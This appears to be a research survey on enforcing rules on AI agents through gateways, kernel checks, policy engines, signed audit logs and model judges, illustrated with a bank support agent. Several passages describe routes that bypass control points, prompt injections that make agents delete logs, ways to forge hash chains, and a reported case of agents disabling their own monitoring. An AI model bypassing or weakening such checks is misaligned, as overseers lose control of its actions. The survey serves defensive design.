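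The share of actions the gateway catches depends on which routes an agent has and how often it uses them, so covering 1 route out of 15 doesn't mean catching 7% of actions. Many agents don't have most of the routes. The bank's support agent can't run code or launch programs. If all its tools are on HTTP servers behind the gateway, nearly everything it can do to the bank's systems goes through that one route. A coding agent that runs its own scripts often uses many of the other routes. Before choosing where to put the check, the bank should list the routes its agent has, because removing a route may be easier than checking it.

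The researchers also sorted existing products into the eight designs, relying mostly on documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and most products used one of the designs with narrower coverage. Only ActPlane enforced rules in the kernel.

### What the test runs measured

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues set up all eight designs with real software and ran the same 15 actions on each. The actions used only four of the 15 routes: HTTP tool calls, calls to a local tool server through a pipe, direct operations on the machine and direct network connections. The results for the other 11 routes come only from the analysis.

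A script replayed the actions through a harness called Pi, with no language model involved, so every design faced the same behaviour. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit served as the gateway. A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel, and the researchers compared its records with the control's own decision log, so a control couldn't get credit just for logging that it had checked something. Before each run, the script also sent an action that the rules had to deny, and continued only after the control had refused and logged it. Otherwise, a control that hadn't finished starting up would have looked like one with poor coverage.

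Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, two were network connections, and six were operations such as writing a file, launching a program or reading credentials.

| Design | HTTP tool calls | Local tool calls | Two network connections | Six other operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | checked | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed |
| Gateway, other traffic blocked | checked | bypassed | prevented | bypassed |
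| Gateway, local tools included | checked | checked | prevented | bypassed |
| Harness permissions, with or without a gateway | checked | checked | bypassed | bypassed |
| Policy engine in the process | checked | checked | bypassed | bypassed |
| Kernel (ActPlane) | bypassed | bypassed | one checked, one bypassed | checked |

The designs below the kernel behaved as the analysis predicted. The plain gateway gave the same results with a second harness, OpenClaw, which suggests that the results come from the gateway's position rather than anything specific to Pi.

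A check in the kernel could cover at most 13 of the routes in the analysis, and a real product may cover far fewer. ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one program as it launched. All seven tool calls bypassed it. A kernel check could in principle cover the operations behind a tool call, but ActPlane had no check attached there. It also missed one of the network connections because of a gap mentioned in its documentation. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions tested.

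ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that bypassed harness permissions. Together, ActPlane and harness permissions would presumably have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers didn't test that combination. They recommend pairing controls at different layers, and this is the best evidence for it in their results.

A bank needs to know more than coverage, because "checked" means only that an action reached an enforcement point. A gateway whose single rule permits every transfer would get the same coverage score as one that enforces the bank's rules. Toyoda and colleagues didn't test whether the controls made correct decisions or withstood attacks.

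### The argument over Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft (2026) released the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026 and described its architecture as inspired by operating systems, with several independent layers of defence. Developers can use the toolkit's policy engine, Agent OS, as a library inside the agent's process, as a gateway or as a separate service next to the agent.

The library is the easiest to adopt. It comes with adapters for more than 20 agent frameworks, so adding it to an existing agent usually takes a few lines of configuration, according to the Microsoft blog post *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026). In May, Microsoft (2026) presented it as adding rules and an audit trail "in the same process", with no change to the agent or its tools. The demonstrations include a bank's loan agent that needs approval for some actions. A check inside the process is also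 fast, taking under 0.1 milliseconds by Microsoft's figures.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, object to that shared process because the policy engine and the agent use the same memory. Any code running in the process could in principle change the state of the rules or call a tool without a rule check. They point out that Agent OS, despite its name, is not an operating-system kernel, because a real kernel keeps its memory out of reach of the programs it controls.

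How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A prompt injection can change which calls the bank's support agent proposes, but it can't directly alter the program's memory unless a tool or library has a flaw. For this agent, a library that checks every call would prevent most of the problems the bank is worried about. The library offers less protection if an agent writes and runs its own code, especially in the same process. Kaptein and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that an organisation can't audit or update rules independently if they are part of the agent's own program. This problem affects even the support agent, because the compliance team would need the developers' help to change the cap.

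Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* largely concedes the objection. It describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware without the isolation of an operating-system kernel, and recommends running it with containers and network restrictions that can catch attempts to escape. The disagreement is therefore more about whether a library plus those other layers is enough than about the facts.

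### Moving the check out of the process

In the gateway form, the toolkit sits between the harness and the tool servers. Microsoft argues that this fills a gap in MCP, which has no step that checks calls against a policy. The gateway scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, checks each call against the rules, and inspects the tool's response before the agent receives it.

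A gateway that runs as a separate process doesn't share memory with the agent, so Zou and colleagues' main objection doesn't apply to it. But it covers fewer routes. When Toyoda and colleagues ran the toolkit as a gateway, the six other operations bypassed it in every variant. By their analysis, a developer who moves from the library to a plain gateway gets a better protected check, but it covers one route instead of five.

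In April 2026, the gateway also had no memory of earlier calls, so it couldn't enforce a rule such as "no outside email after reading a statement." Microsoft listed rules about sequences of calls as planned work.

Microsoft's *Securing OpenClaw with the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a third arrangement, in which the policy engine runs in a sidecar, a separate container next to the agent's. This separates their memory, but automatic interception is still only a planned feature, so the operator has to write code that calls the sidecar before each tool runs. If that code omits the call for one tool, that tool runs unchecked.

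The sidecar has separate memory, but the agent's side still decides whether to ask it for a verdict. Kaptein and colleagues call this voluntary compliance. Compliance is enforced only if the system is built so that no action can run without a verdict, and they argue that only enforced compliance provides guarantees an organisation can verify.

### AgentKernel's alternative

Zou and colleagues propose a separate security layer with three interfaces that an agent must use to reach its model, its tools and its stored memory. Because the kernel has no information about tool calls, the layer works out what a tool should be allowed to do before the tool starts, using the agent's permissions, the tool's declared needs and the origin of the data involved. The kernel then enforces those limits on the tool's process and on any process the tool starts.

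For the bank, the security layer could check what a call to `read_statement` means before it runs, approve it, and limit the tool to one database. If the tool then tried to connect elsewhere, the kernel would block the connection.

The design remains untested, and the paper doesn't measure how long the checks take or how well they withstand attacks. Two of the components that decide what to allow are themselves language models, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how well these resist manipulation. The checks also depend on the three interfaces being the only way to reach models, tools and storage. An agent that still holds a working password for the payment system can bypass the interface, and the researchers leave it to the operator to prevent this.

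The researchers criticise Microsoft for putting the policy engine in the agent's process, but they say that AgentKernel can itself be embedded in an application as a library. They argue that the form of deployment matters less as long as the agent has no other access to its resources. Their objection to Microsoft's toolkit is sound, but it also applies to an embedded AgentKernel, which would seem to share the agent's memory too unless some other barrier protected it.

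Zou and colleagues suggest using the two systems together, with Microsoft's toolkit running on top of AgentKernel. The toolkit would provide the rules, and AgentKernel would make sure that nothing bypasses them.

The bank can get much of this protection for transfers more simply, by keeping the payment system's credentials in the gateway and configuring the payment system to refuse requests from anywhere else. Any transfer that bypasses the gateway then fails. This wouldn't protect files on the agent's own machine, but a support agent has little reason to touch those.

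### Protecting the check itself

The agent also must not be able to weaken the enforcement point that controls it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

The obvious precaution is to keep the rules where the agent can only read them, or can't reach them at all. Microsoft's sidecar example does this by giving the policy engine a read-only copy of the rule files. More worryingly, the toolkit also sorts agents into four levels of privilege by a trust score from 0 to 1,000, and mosiddi lists "can modify policies" among the powers of an agent with 900 or more. New agents start at the lowest level and move up as they earn trust. As with the trust factor in Governance-as-a-Service, a high score doesn't rule out a prompt injection, and here a redirected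 agent could change the rules meant to stop it. Operators can redefine the levels, and a bank should make sure that no score lets an agent edit policy.

The facts that the rules use need the same protection. Microsoft has published the Agent Control Specification, a common format for checks at eight moments in an agent's run, and the next version of the toolkit will adopt it. The policy engine in this design keeps no history. At each check, the harness, which is the program that runs the agent, sends a snapshot of everything the rules may need, such as earlier tool calls and approvals. The bank's verification rule would work with this design, but only if the snapshot is accurate. Moving the policy engine to another machine wouldn't help much if a compromised harness could send it a false history. The harness also carries out the verdict, so the bank has to trust it to stop when the verdict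 is deny.

Even without tampering, a check does nothing if it has no rules to enforce. If an operator installs the toolkit but forgets to load any rules, it allows every action by default, while the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends switching to default deny. An operator could easily make this mistake by following the sidecar guide, which says to supply rules as files in a mounted folder but also lists loading rule files from that folder as a feature still in development. Anyone following the guide should check that the rules are in force before relying on them. The test from guardscope works well here. The operator sends an action that the rules must deny and doesn't let the agent start until the service has refused it. For example, the bank could try to transfer $6,000 between two of its own test accounts after every change to the system.

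### Checks before an action and reviews after it

All the positions described so far allow the check to hold an action until it reaches a verdict. The alternative is to let actions run and review the logs afterwards. Kaptein and colleagues consider the choice between these approaches the most consequential one in building such a system, because a later review can only detect a violation, not prevent it. They recommend such reviews only as a fallback when the organisation doesn't control the environment the agent runs in.

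Suppose the bank pays another company to answer complaints with an agent that runs on that company's servers. The bank receives a log every night but can't intercept calls. It can still run its rules over the log and use the findings to raise an alarm, suspend the service or decide whether the agent may start new tasks. But if a law requires prevention, as the SEC's rule does for orders entering a market, reviewing the log afterward isn't enough.

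If the complaints agent issues refunds through the bank's own payment system, however, the bank can check those requests when they arrive, even though it controls nothing on the other company's servers. The nightly review then has to cover only the actions that never touch the bank's systems, such as the emails the agent sends to customers.

Whether a check runs early enough also depends on which effect the bank wants to stop. The Agent Control Specification includes a check after a tool has run but before the model receives the result. This check is too late to stop a transfer, but it can remove another customer's transactions from a `read_statement` result before the agent can repeat them.

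The harm from a late discovery depends on whether someone can undo the action. The bank may be able to recall a transfer if a review flags it within minutes. Microsoft's toolkit can run compensating actions when a later step in a sequence fails, and mosiddi gives the example of an agent that drafts an email, sends it and then fails to update the customer database. Software can delete the draft, but it can't take back an email the customer has read. The bank should therefore check emails that contain account details before sending them, but could accept a later review for changes to its internal notes.

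A bank that checks transfers in advance still has a reason to review them afterwards, because the decision log contains only the actions that reached the check. Toyoda and colleagues found the actions that never reached it by comparing the log with an independent record from the kernel. The bank's payment system already keeps an independent record of transfers, so each night the bank can look in the decision log for an "allow" verdict for every transfer the agent made. Any transfer without one must have taken a route that the check doesn't cover.

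## What should each check record, and when can the record be trusted?

The nightly comparison with the payment system works only if the log entries contain enough detail to match them to payments and nobody has edited them.

### A log entry for one refused transfer

Suppose a customer who moved $1,800 in the morning asks to transfer another $3,500 in the evening, and the 12-hour cap stops the transfer. The bank's log entry could look like this:

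| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 20618 | Whether an entry is missing from the sequence |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 19:42:07 UTC | When the check ran |
| Agent | support-agent, release 8.2, session 771 | Which software proposed the transfer, and in which conversation |
| User | Customer 2093, from the login token | On whose behalf the agent was acting |
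| Tool | `initiate_transfer` | What kind of action it was |
| Arguments | From account 4417 to account 9052, $3,500 | What exactly would have happened |
| Policy version | 14, with a hash of the rule text | Which rules were in force |
| Rules matched | "Verified transfers" (permit), "12-hour cap" (forbid) | Why the service refused |
| Facts used | Account 4417 verified at 19:40; $1,800 moved since 07:42 | What information the rules relied on |
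| Verdict | Deny | What the service decided |
| Mode | Enforced | Whether the verdict had any effect |
| Approver | None | Who, if anyone, agreed to the action |
| Outcome | Tool not called; error returned to the agent | What happened in the end |
| Previous hash | Hash of record 20617 | Whether someone has changed an earlier entry |

Each record should include the check's mode. AWS's log-only mode also produces denials but doesn't block the action, so without this field a reviewer could take a denial as proof that no money moved.

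The service can record the outcome of a refused transfer immediately, but it has to write the entry for an allowed transfer before the tool runs. It should add the outcome later as a separate entry with the same transfer number, because editing the original would look just like tampering.

The bank should also log refused attempts as carefully as successful ones. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is refused, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected an honest mistake or found wording that got around the rule.

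### Replaying the decision

A good entry lets a reviewer replay the decision by running the same rules on the same information and comparing the verdicts. A replay needs the request, the facts, the full text of policy version 14 and the version of the program that evaluated it. It doesn't need the language model, because the rules would give the same verdict whatever the agent's reason for proposing the transfer.

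The facts matter most because they change. Suppose the reviewer replays the check at nine the next morning, using the 12-hour total from the payment system instead of the one in the log entry. By then the total no longer includes the $1,800, so the replay allows the $3,500 transfer and the original refusal looks like an error. If a rule depends on how a language model classifies something, such as whether a complaint describes a bank error, the log should contain the model's answer, because the model might answer differently a second time.

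In Nian and colleagues' scheme, an auditor who checks a rule against the log can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the question is undecidable because the log lacks a field the rule needs. If the bank never logs whether the customer was verified, the verification rule is undecidable for every transfer, no matter how many transfers the log contains. They prove this, though they admit it isn't a deep result. Before the agent starts work, the bank should check that the log has a field for every fact its rules use.

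### Five requirements for an audit

Nian and colleagues argue that a defensible audit has five requirements:

- Action recoverability: the record contains the relevant actions in enough detail to reconstruct them.
- Lifecycle coverage: it also contains retries, approvals, fallbacks and handovers between agents.
- Policy checkability: an auditor can determine mechanically whether the agent followed each rule.
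- Responsibility attribution: the auditor can trace an action back through every agent and tool to the person who started it.
- Evidence integrity: nobody can change the record without detection.

The bank's entry does fairly well on the first three. It would fail on attribution if another agent had delegated the task to the support agent, because the entry names only the agent that made the call. The bank could fix this by adding the identifier of the request that started the task.

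The requirements make a useful checklist, but the evidence for them is thin. Nian and colleagues define an audit verdict as having five parts, and their claim that an audit needs all five follows from that definition. Their scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, mostly tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They take this as a sign that the projects aren't ready for audits, but a project could have such flaws and still keep an excellent log. They also acknowledge that they haven't fully audited any deployed system, and they don't say how complete a record has to be. Their method covers only rules a machine can check, so it can't determine whether an email disclosed something that could identify a customer.

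They also propose an Auditability Card, on which a developer answers one question about each of the five requirements and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. One possible answer to the sixth is a method that places statistical signals in text as agents write it. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. It might help the bank find out which of several agents wrote an email, but it can't show whether the email broke a rule.

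### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. The same data always gives the same number, and a good function makes it infeasible to find different data that gives that number. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it, so each record's hash depends on that record and all earlier ones.

A toy version is simple enough to work out by hand. Take the hash of the previous record, multiply it by 10, add the amount of the transfer, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. (A real hash would cover the whole entry, not just the amount.) Three transfers give this chain:

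| Record | Amount | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | 0 | 0 + 1,200 = 1,200 | 203 |
| 2 | $4,900 | 203 | 2,030 + 4,900 = 6,930 | 948 |
| 3 | $300 | 948 | 9,480 + 300 = 9,780 | 807 |

Suppose an employee changes the amount in record 2 to $900. An auditor who recalculates its hash gets 2,030 + 900 = 2,930, which leaves a remainder of 936. Record 3 still contains 948 as the previous hash, so the auditor knows something has changed.

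A careful employee would also replace the 948 in record 3 with 936. This changes the hash of record 3 from 807 to 687, but all three records are consistent again. In a longer chain, a short program could recalculate everything after the change in seconds, so the chain alone stops only a careless forger. The chain is useful mainly because it reduces the whole history to one number, the latest hash, which the bank can protect much more easily than a million records.

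The bank can protect the latest hash with a digital signature. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the service signed 807, the employee would need the private key to produce a valid signature for 687. The bank can also send 807 to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. If it sends the latest hash every hour, a forger can change only the current hour's records without leaving a mismatch.

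The toy function also shows why the choice of hash function matters. If the employee changes $4,900 to $912 instead of $900, record 2 still has a hash of 948, so nobody notices. SHA-256, a standard hash function with about 10^77 possible values, is designed to make finding such a match infeasible.

### What the chain cannot reveal

An action that never reached the check has no record number and leaves no gap, so the chain looks complete without it.

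An entry that was false from the start also passes every test. Suppose a bug makes the identity system report that account 4417 has been verified when it hasn't. The service records the false status, then hashes and signs the entry. The signature proves that the service wrote the entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the account was verified. Replaying the check gives the same verdict because it uses the same false status. To find the error, the bank has to compare the entry with an independent source, such as the identity provider's own log.

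Anyone who holds the private key can rewrite the whole log. They can change record 2, recalculate the later hashes and sign the result, and the signature will still verify against the public key. The bank can make this harder by keeping the key in a hardware device that signs new entries but never releases the key. However, an administrator who can make the device sign anything could still rewrite the log. An outside copy of the latest hash would still reveal the change.

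Forgers can also delete the end of the log without recalculating anything. If someone removes record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain that ends at 948. The service may well have signed 948 when it was the latest hash, in which case the shortened log also has a genuine signature. Only someone who has already seen 807 can tell that a record is missing.

Nian and colleagues rank log integrity on four levels: no protection (0), append-only storage (1), a hash chain (2) and digital signatures (3). This ranking is too simple. An insider has more freedom to alter a hash chain in an ordinary database, with no outside copy, than records in storage that really doesn't permit changes. The highest level also doesn't require an outside copy, so a log that the bank alone controls and signs could reach it, even though the bank's signature is weak evidence of integrity when the bank itself is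 under suspicion.

### Aegis

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source service that combines a rule check with a signed log. The service supports 14 agent frameworks. It modifies the libraries an agent uses to contact its model, so that each tool call goes to a gateway before it runs. The gateway extracts all the text from the call's arguments, searches it for 22 patterns typical of attacks and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It signs every log entry with the agent's key and links the entries with SHA-256.

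Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that Yuan and colleagues compiled. Eleven were prompt injections, and another 11 were SQL injections, which smuggle commands into a database query. Aegis also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. All six were ordinary database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common form of SQL injection. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.

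Aegis's perfect score mainly confirms that its patterns work as intended, because the 48 attacks came from published lists of known techniques and the patterns look for the same kinds of techniques. The patterns would miss a fraudulent transfer of $1,800, because an account number and an amount contain no suspicious text. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a perfect score would be compatible with missing up to about 6% of attacks.

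The 1.2% also depends on the test's mix of calls. An agent that writes a lot of database queries could trigger many more false alarms, and the bank's agent, which writes none, might trigger hardly any. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover every kind of attack and that Aegis may miss new ones.

Aegis shows that a signed log can run alongside a fast rule check, but its tests measured blocking, delay and false alarms, not whether someone could falsify the log. Nian and colleagues, two of whom also built Aegis, give its log their highest integrity level. They note on their card that Aegis records which agent made a call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it, and that it cannot recover missing logs.

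In the Aegis paper's opening example, someone asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and an instruction planted in the feedback makes the agent send the database a command that deletes the table `audit_log`. A hash chain in that table would have disappeared with the records. The log therefore needs to be stored somewhere the agent's own credentials don't give it access to.

### Receipts that outsiders can check

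A customer or regulator may want evidence of a decision without trusting the bank's systems. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a service that issues a signed receipt for each decision. The service consults three sources: the permissions granted to the agent, the owner's rules, and a description of the action's effects from the site where it takes place. It then applies the strictest of the three answers. The receipt contains the action, the three answers, the final verdict and references to the exact version of each source. The agent signs the receipt first, and then the service signs both the receipt and the agent's signature.

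To check a receipt, an outsider verifies both signatures, then fetches the versions it refers to and replays the decision. The outsider must therefore be allowed to read the rules. A bank may be willing to show its fraud rules to a regulator, but it won't want to show them to every customer who disputes a refusal.

In Kaul and colleagues' example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its permissions allow this, but version 3 of the owner's rules requires a review, so the verdict is "review" and a person has to approve. The service writes the receipt as soon as it reaches a verdict, and the example receipt has no field for who later approved the campaign or whether it ran. The bank would need further records to show both.

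AgentBound also assumes that nobody has stolen the keys and that the receipts are in append-only storage. The two signatures would help most if different organisations held the keys, because a bank that runs both the agent and the service could produce both itself. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet published results, so AgentBound remains a proposal.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) fills some of the gaps with a certificate that follows an action from start to finish. The service checks the action, opens a certificate, records what the agent assumed, waits for approval if necessary and adds the outcome. A blocked action also gets a complete certificate, which proves that it didn't run. The certificate also records whether the approval step could have stopped the action, because some systems report an action only after it has happened,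 when approval can no longer prevent it.

Wang's replay recalculates the decision and checks for four problems: missing evidence, contents that no longer match their recorded hash, a change in the policy, and a materially different risk assessment. The bank could use the same tests to detect whether an employee has edited version 14 of its rules without giving it a new number.

Unlike AgentBound, this system has test results. Wang turned 24 scenarios into 96 test cases by running each on four types of agent platform. The system made the expected decision in all 96 cases, and all were ready for replay. But only about half of the expected platform receipts were present (0.516 on Wang's completeness measure), because some platforms provide little or no information before an action runs. When Wang switched off the part that protects integrity, the decisions stayed the same, but none of the records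 kept a stable hash and only 71% of the certificates could be completed.

Wang has published the totals but not the scenarios or the thresholds, so other researchers can't repeat the test. Perfect decisions on a private benchmark that the system's developer wrote are weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. The low figure for receipts is more informative, since Wang had no reason to understate it. It suggests that a bank with agents on several platforms will get much better records from some platforms than from others.

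### What the log costs

The most serious risk of logging is to privacy. If the bank logs every argument of `send_email`, the log contains every email the agent has tried to send, including those the service blocked because they contained another customer's data. A thief who couldn't get into the bank's systems might find that data in the log.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR, which limit organisations to collecting the data they need. They suggest redaction, encryption and storing hashes instead of contents, but haven't established which of these leaves enough information for an audit. Redaction can easily remove too much. If the bank removes the recipient from each email entry, an auditor can't tell from the record whether the email complied with a rule about permitted recipients.

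Replacing an account number with its hash doesn't fully protect it, because there are few enough account numbers that a thief could hash them all and look for a match. The bank should add a long random value to each number before hashing it, and store the number and the random value outside the chain under stricter access controls.

This arrangement also lets the bank delete personal data, which it can't keep forever, even though the chain is meant to reveal any removal. If only the hash is in the chain, the chain remains valid after the bank deletes the account number and the random value at the end of the retention period. Nobody can replay the decision after that, so the bank should keep the details for as long as a customer can dispute a transfer.

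If a customer disputes a refusal, the bank should also be able to prove that the entry is genuine without revealing other customers' entries. It can do this if the chain links hashes of entries instead of the entries themselves, because the auditor then needs only the disputed entry and a list of hashes. A company that runs the service for several banks could keep a separate chain for each bank. It should also regularly sign a list of the latest hashes from all the chains, since otherwise an entire chain could disappear unnoticed.

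Storage is a smaller problem. At 2 kilobytes per entry and 100,000 checks a day, the log grows by about 73 gigabytes a year, and an ordinary computer can recalculate all the hashes in minutes. If the bank also stores every bank statement and conversation, the log could easily be a hundred times larger. Each entry needs the hash of the one before it, so several gateways can't add to the same chain at once, which may limit a busy service. Giving each gateway its own chain solves this.

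### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require logs for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and oversee its operation.

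Article 12 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws in Annex I. Many websites and guides still give the old date of 2 August 2026. A system already in use on the new date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

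The bank's support agent is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance classifies a system that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not one that helps customers fill in a credit application or handles complaints about a loan decision. Its examples of high-risk uses don't include moving money or sending email. If the bank had the agent assess loan applicants, Article 12 would cover it.

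The Act leaves most of the log's contents open, listing minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't mention rule versions, replay, hash chains or signatures. A plain text file that an administrator can edit might satisfy its wording, though a court or regulator might give it little weight.

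*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a conference paper, interprets the article more strictly. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together. It contends that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight in name only. For a transfer that an employee approved, this would mean recording the employee's name and what they saw before approving it.

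Providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*, and the law firm Taylor Wessing describes the same minimum for organisations that use such systems. Financial institutions that are providers keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law requires. Under that law, the bank may well have to keep them for much longer than six months.

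## How do rule checks compare with classifiers and model judges?

When the bank's service refuses a $6,000 transfer, the log names the rule that applied. Emails are harder to check with rules. The bank permits `send_email` without conditions, so its agent could send a customer this message: "Thank you for your patience. We will refund your late fee automatically, so you don't need to do anything." If the bank refunds the fee only to customers who file a claim by Friday, the email will cost this customer money. But the email is polite, goes to the right person, and contains no number that a rule could compare with a limit.

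Classifiers and model judges can assess what a text means, although they are less predictable than rules.

### From a score to a verdict

Developers usually train a classifier on examples that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. The classifier then scores each new text, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold.

AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that scores text and leaves the decision about what to do to the application. The application sends a text and a list of categories and gets back a number between 0 and 1 for each finding. A sample result in AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* gives 0.6 for "jailbreak" (an attempt to talk a model out of its restrictions) and 0.2 for "prompt leakage" (an attempt to make it reveal its instructions). An application with a threshold of 0.5 would block this text,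 while one with a threshold of 0.7 would let it through. The 0.6 measures severity, not the probability of an attack.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose three harmful emails score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 misses one harmful email and blocks no harmless ones. A threshold of 0.3 catches all the harmful emails but also blocks a harmless one. AWS recommends running a classifier in log-only mode for days or weeks, then comparing thresholds on human-labelled texts.

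The same text can also get different scores. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) sent the same threat in Japanese four times to AWS's violence filter, which blocked it three times. Jinno suspects the score fluctuated around the threshold.

Early guardrails for language models mostly dealt with conversation. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, is a language model trained to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, released the same year, let developers script how a chatbot should handle certain topics. These filters are still useful for catching threats and leaked passwords, but they would give the bank's misleading email a low risk score. Even a classifier trained on misleading emails would have difficulty detecting it, because recognizing that the promise is false requires the bank's refund policy,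 which isn't in the email.

### How a model judge decides

A model judge reads its criteria from a prompt, along with the proposed action and some or all of the conversation, and returns a decision. The bank could add "Do not promise a refund that the customer still has to claim" to the prompt this afternoon, without training anything.

The best-documented judge in wide use belongs to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands. Auto mode, which Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates to 24 March 2026, has a second model make most of these decisions. (Anthropic calls it a classifier, but it works from a written prompt, so "judge" fits better here.)

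According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules allow tools that only read or search, as well as edits inside the project's folder, which the user can undo. A model judge reviews everything else, such as shell commands and web requests. Auto mode also suspends any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command, because it would let the most dangerous commands bypass the judge.

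The judge's prompt describes which systems the user trusts, lists more than 20 kinds of action to block, and gives a few exceptions. The judge must also check whether the user authorised the action itself, not merely a related goal. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. The judge should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

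The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't influence the judge with an argument such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier", and an instruction planted on a web page doesn't reach the judge directly. When Anthropic tried showing the judge everything, it became worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the judge then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

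The judge works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If that answer is "block", the same model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
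| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it reduces false alarms and increases misses. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

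### What the later figures show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports several further tests. Auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while paid testers who were shown the same commands in approval prompts caught 13.6%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the judge more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The changes also helped on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, where the judge caught about half of those it had previously missed.

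Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but this is little evidence about the judge because the average success rate was only 0.09% without any guardrail. In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding agent Codex, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time in a mode that reviews actions automatically. That review stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, though OpenAI has since released a new version of it.

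In its documentation, Anthropic recommends that Claude Code users add a deny rule for any action that must never happen. Deny rules apply before the model judge and in every mode. A user can also write "don't push" in the conversation, and the judge will block pushes, but Claude Code shortens long conversations, which can remove that message.

Model judges have their clearest advantage over rules with shell commands. A rule matches the command as written, and there are many ways to write a command that deletes a file. Anthropic instructs the judge to evaluate an action's real effect, including what a script does when the agent writes one and then runs it. A rule can check the bank's `initiate_transfer` more easily, because the tool does one thing and the amount is always in the same field.

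### PolicyGuide: judging a whole procedure

Auto mode's judge runs when the agent proposes an action, but some violations happen earlier. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, give the example of the telecoms tasks in τ²-bench, where the agent helps customers repair their phone service. Customers make many of the fixes on their own phones, following the agent's instructions. If the agent skips a diagnostic step, there may be no tool call for a gateway to refuse. Kang and colleagues prove that a check on certain actions can guarantee that the agent follows a procedure only if every possible first mistake is one of those actions.

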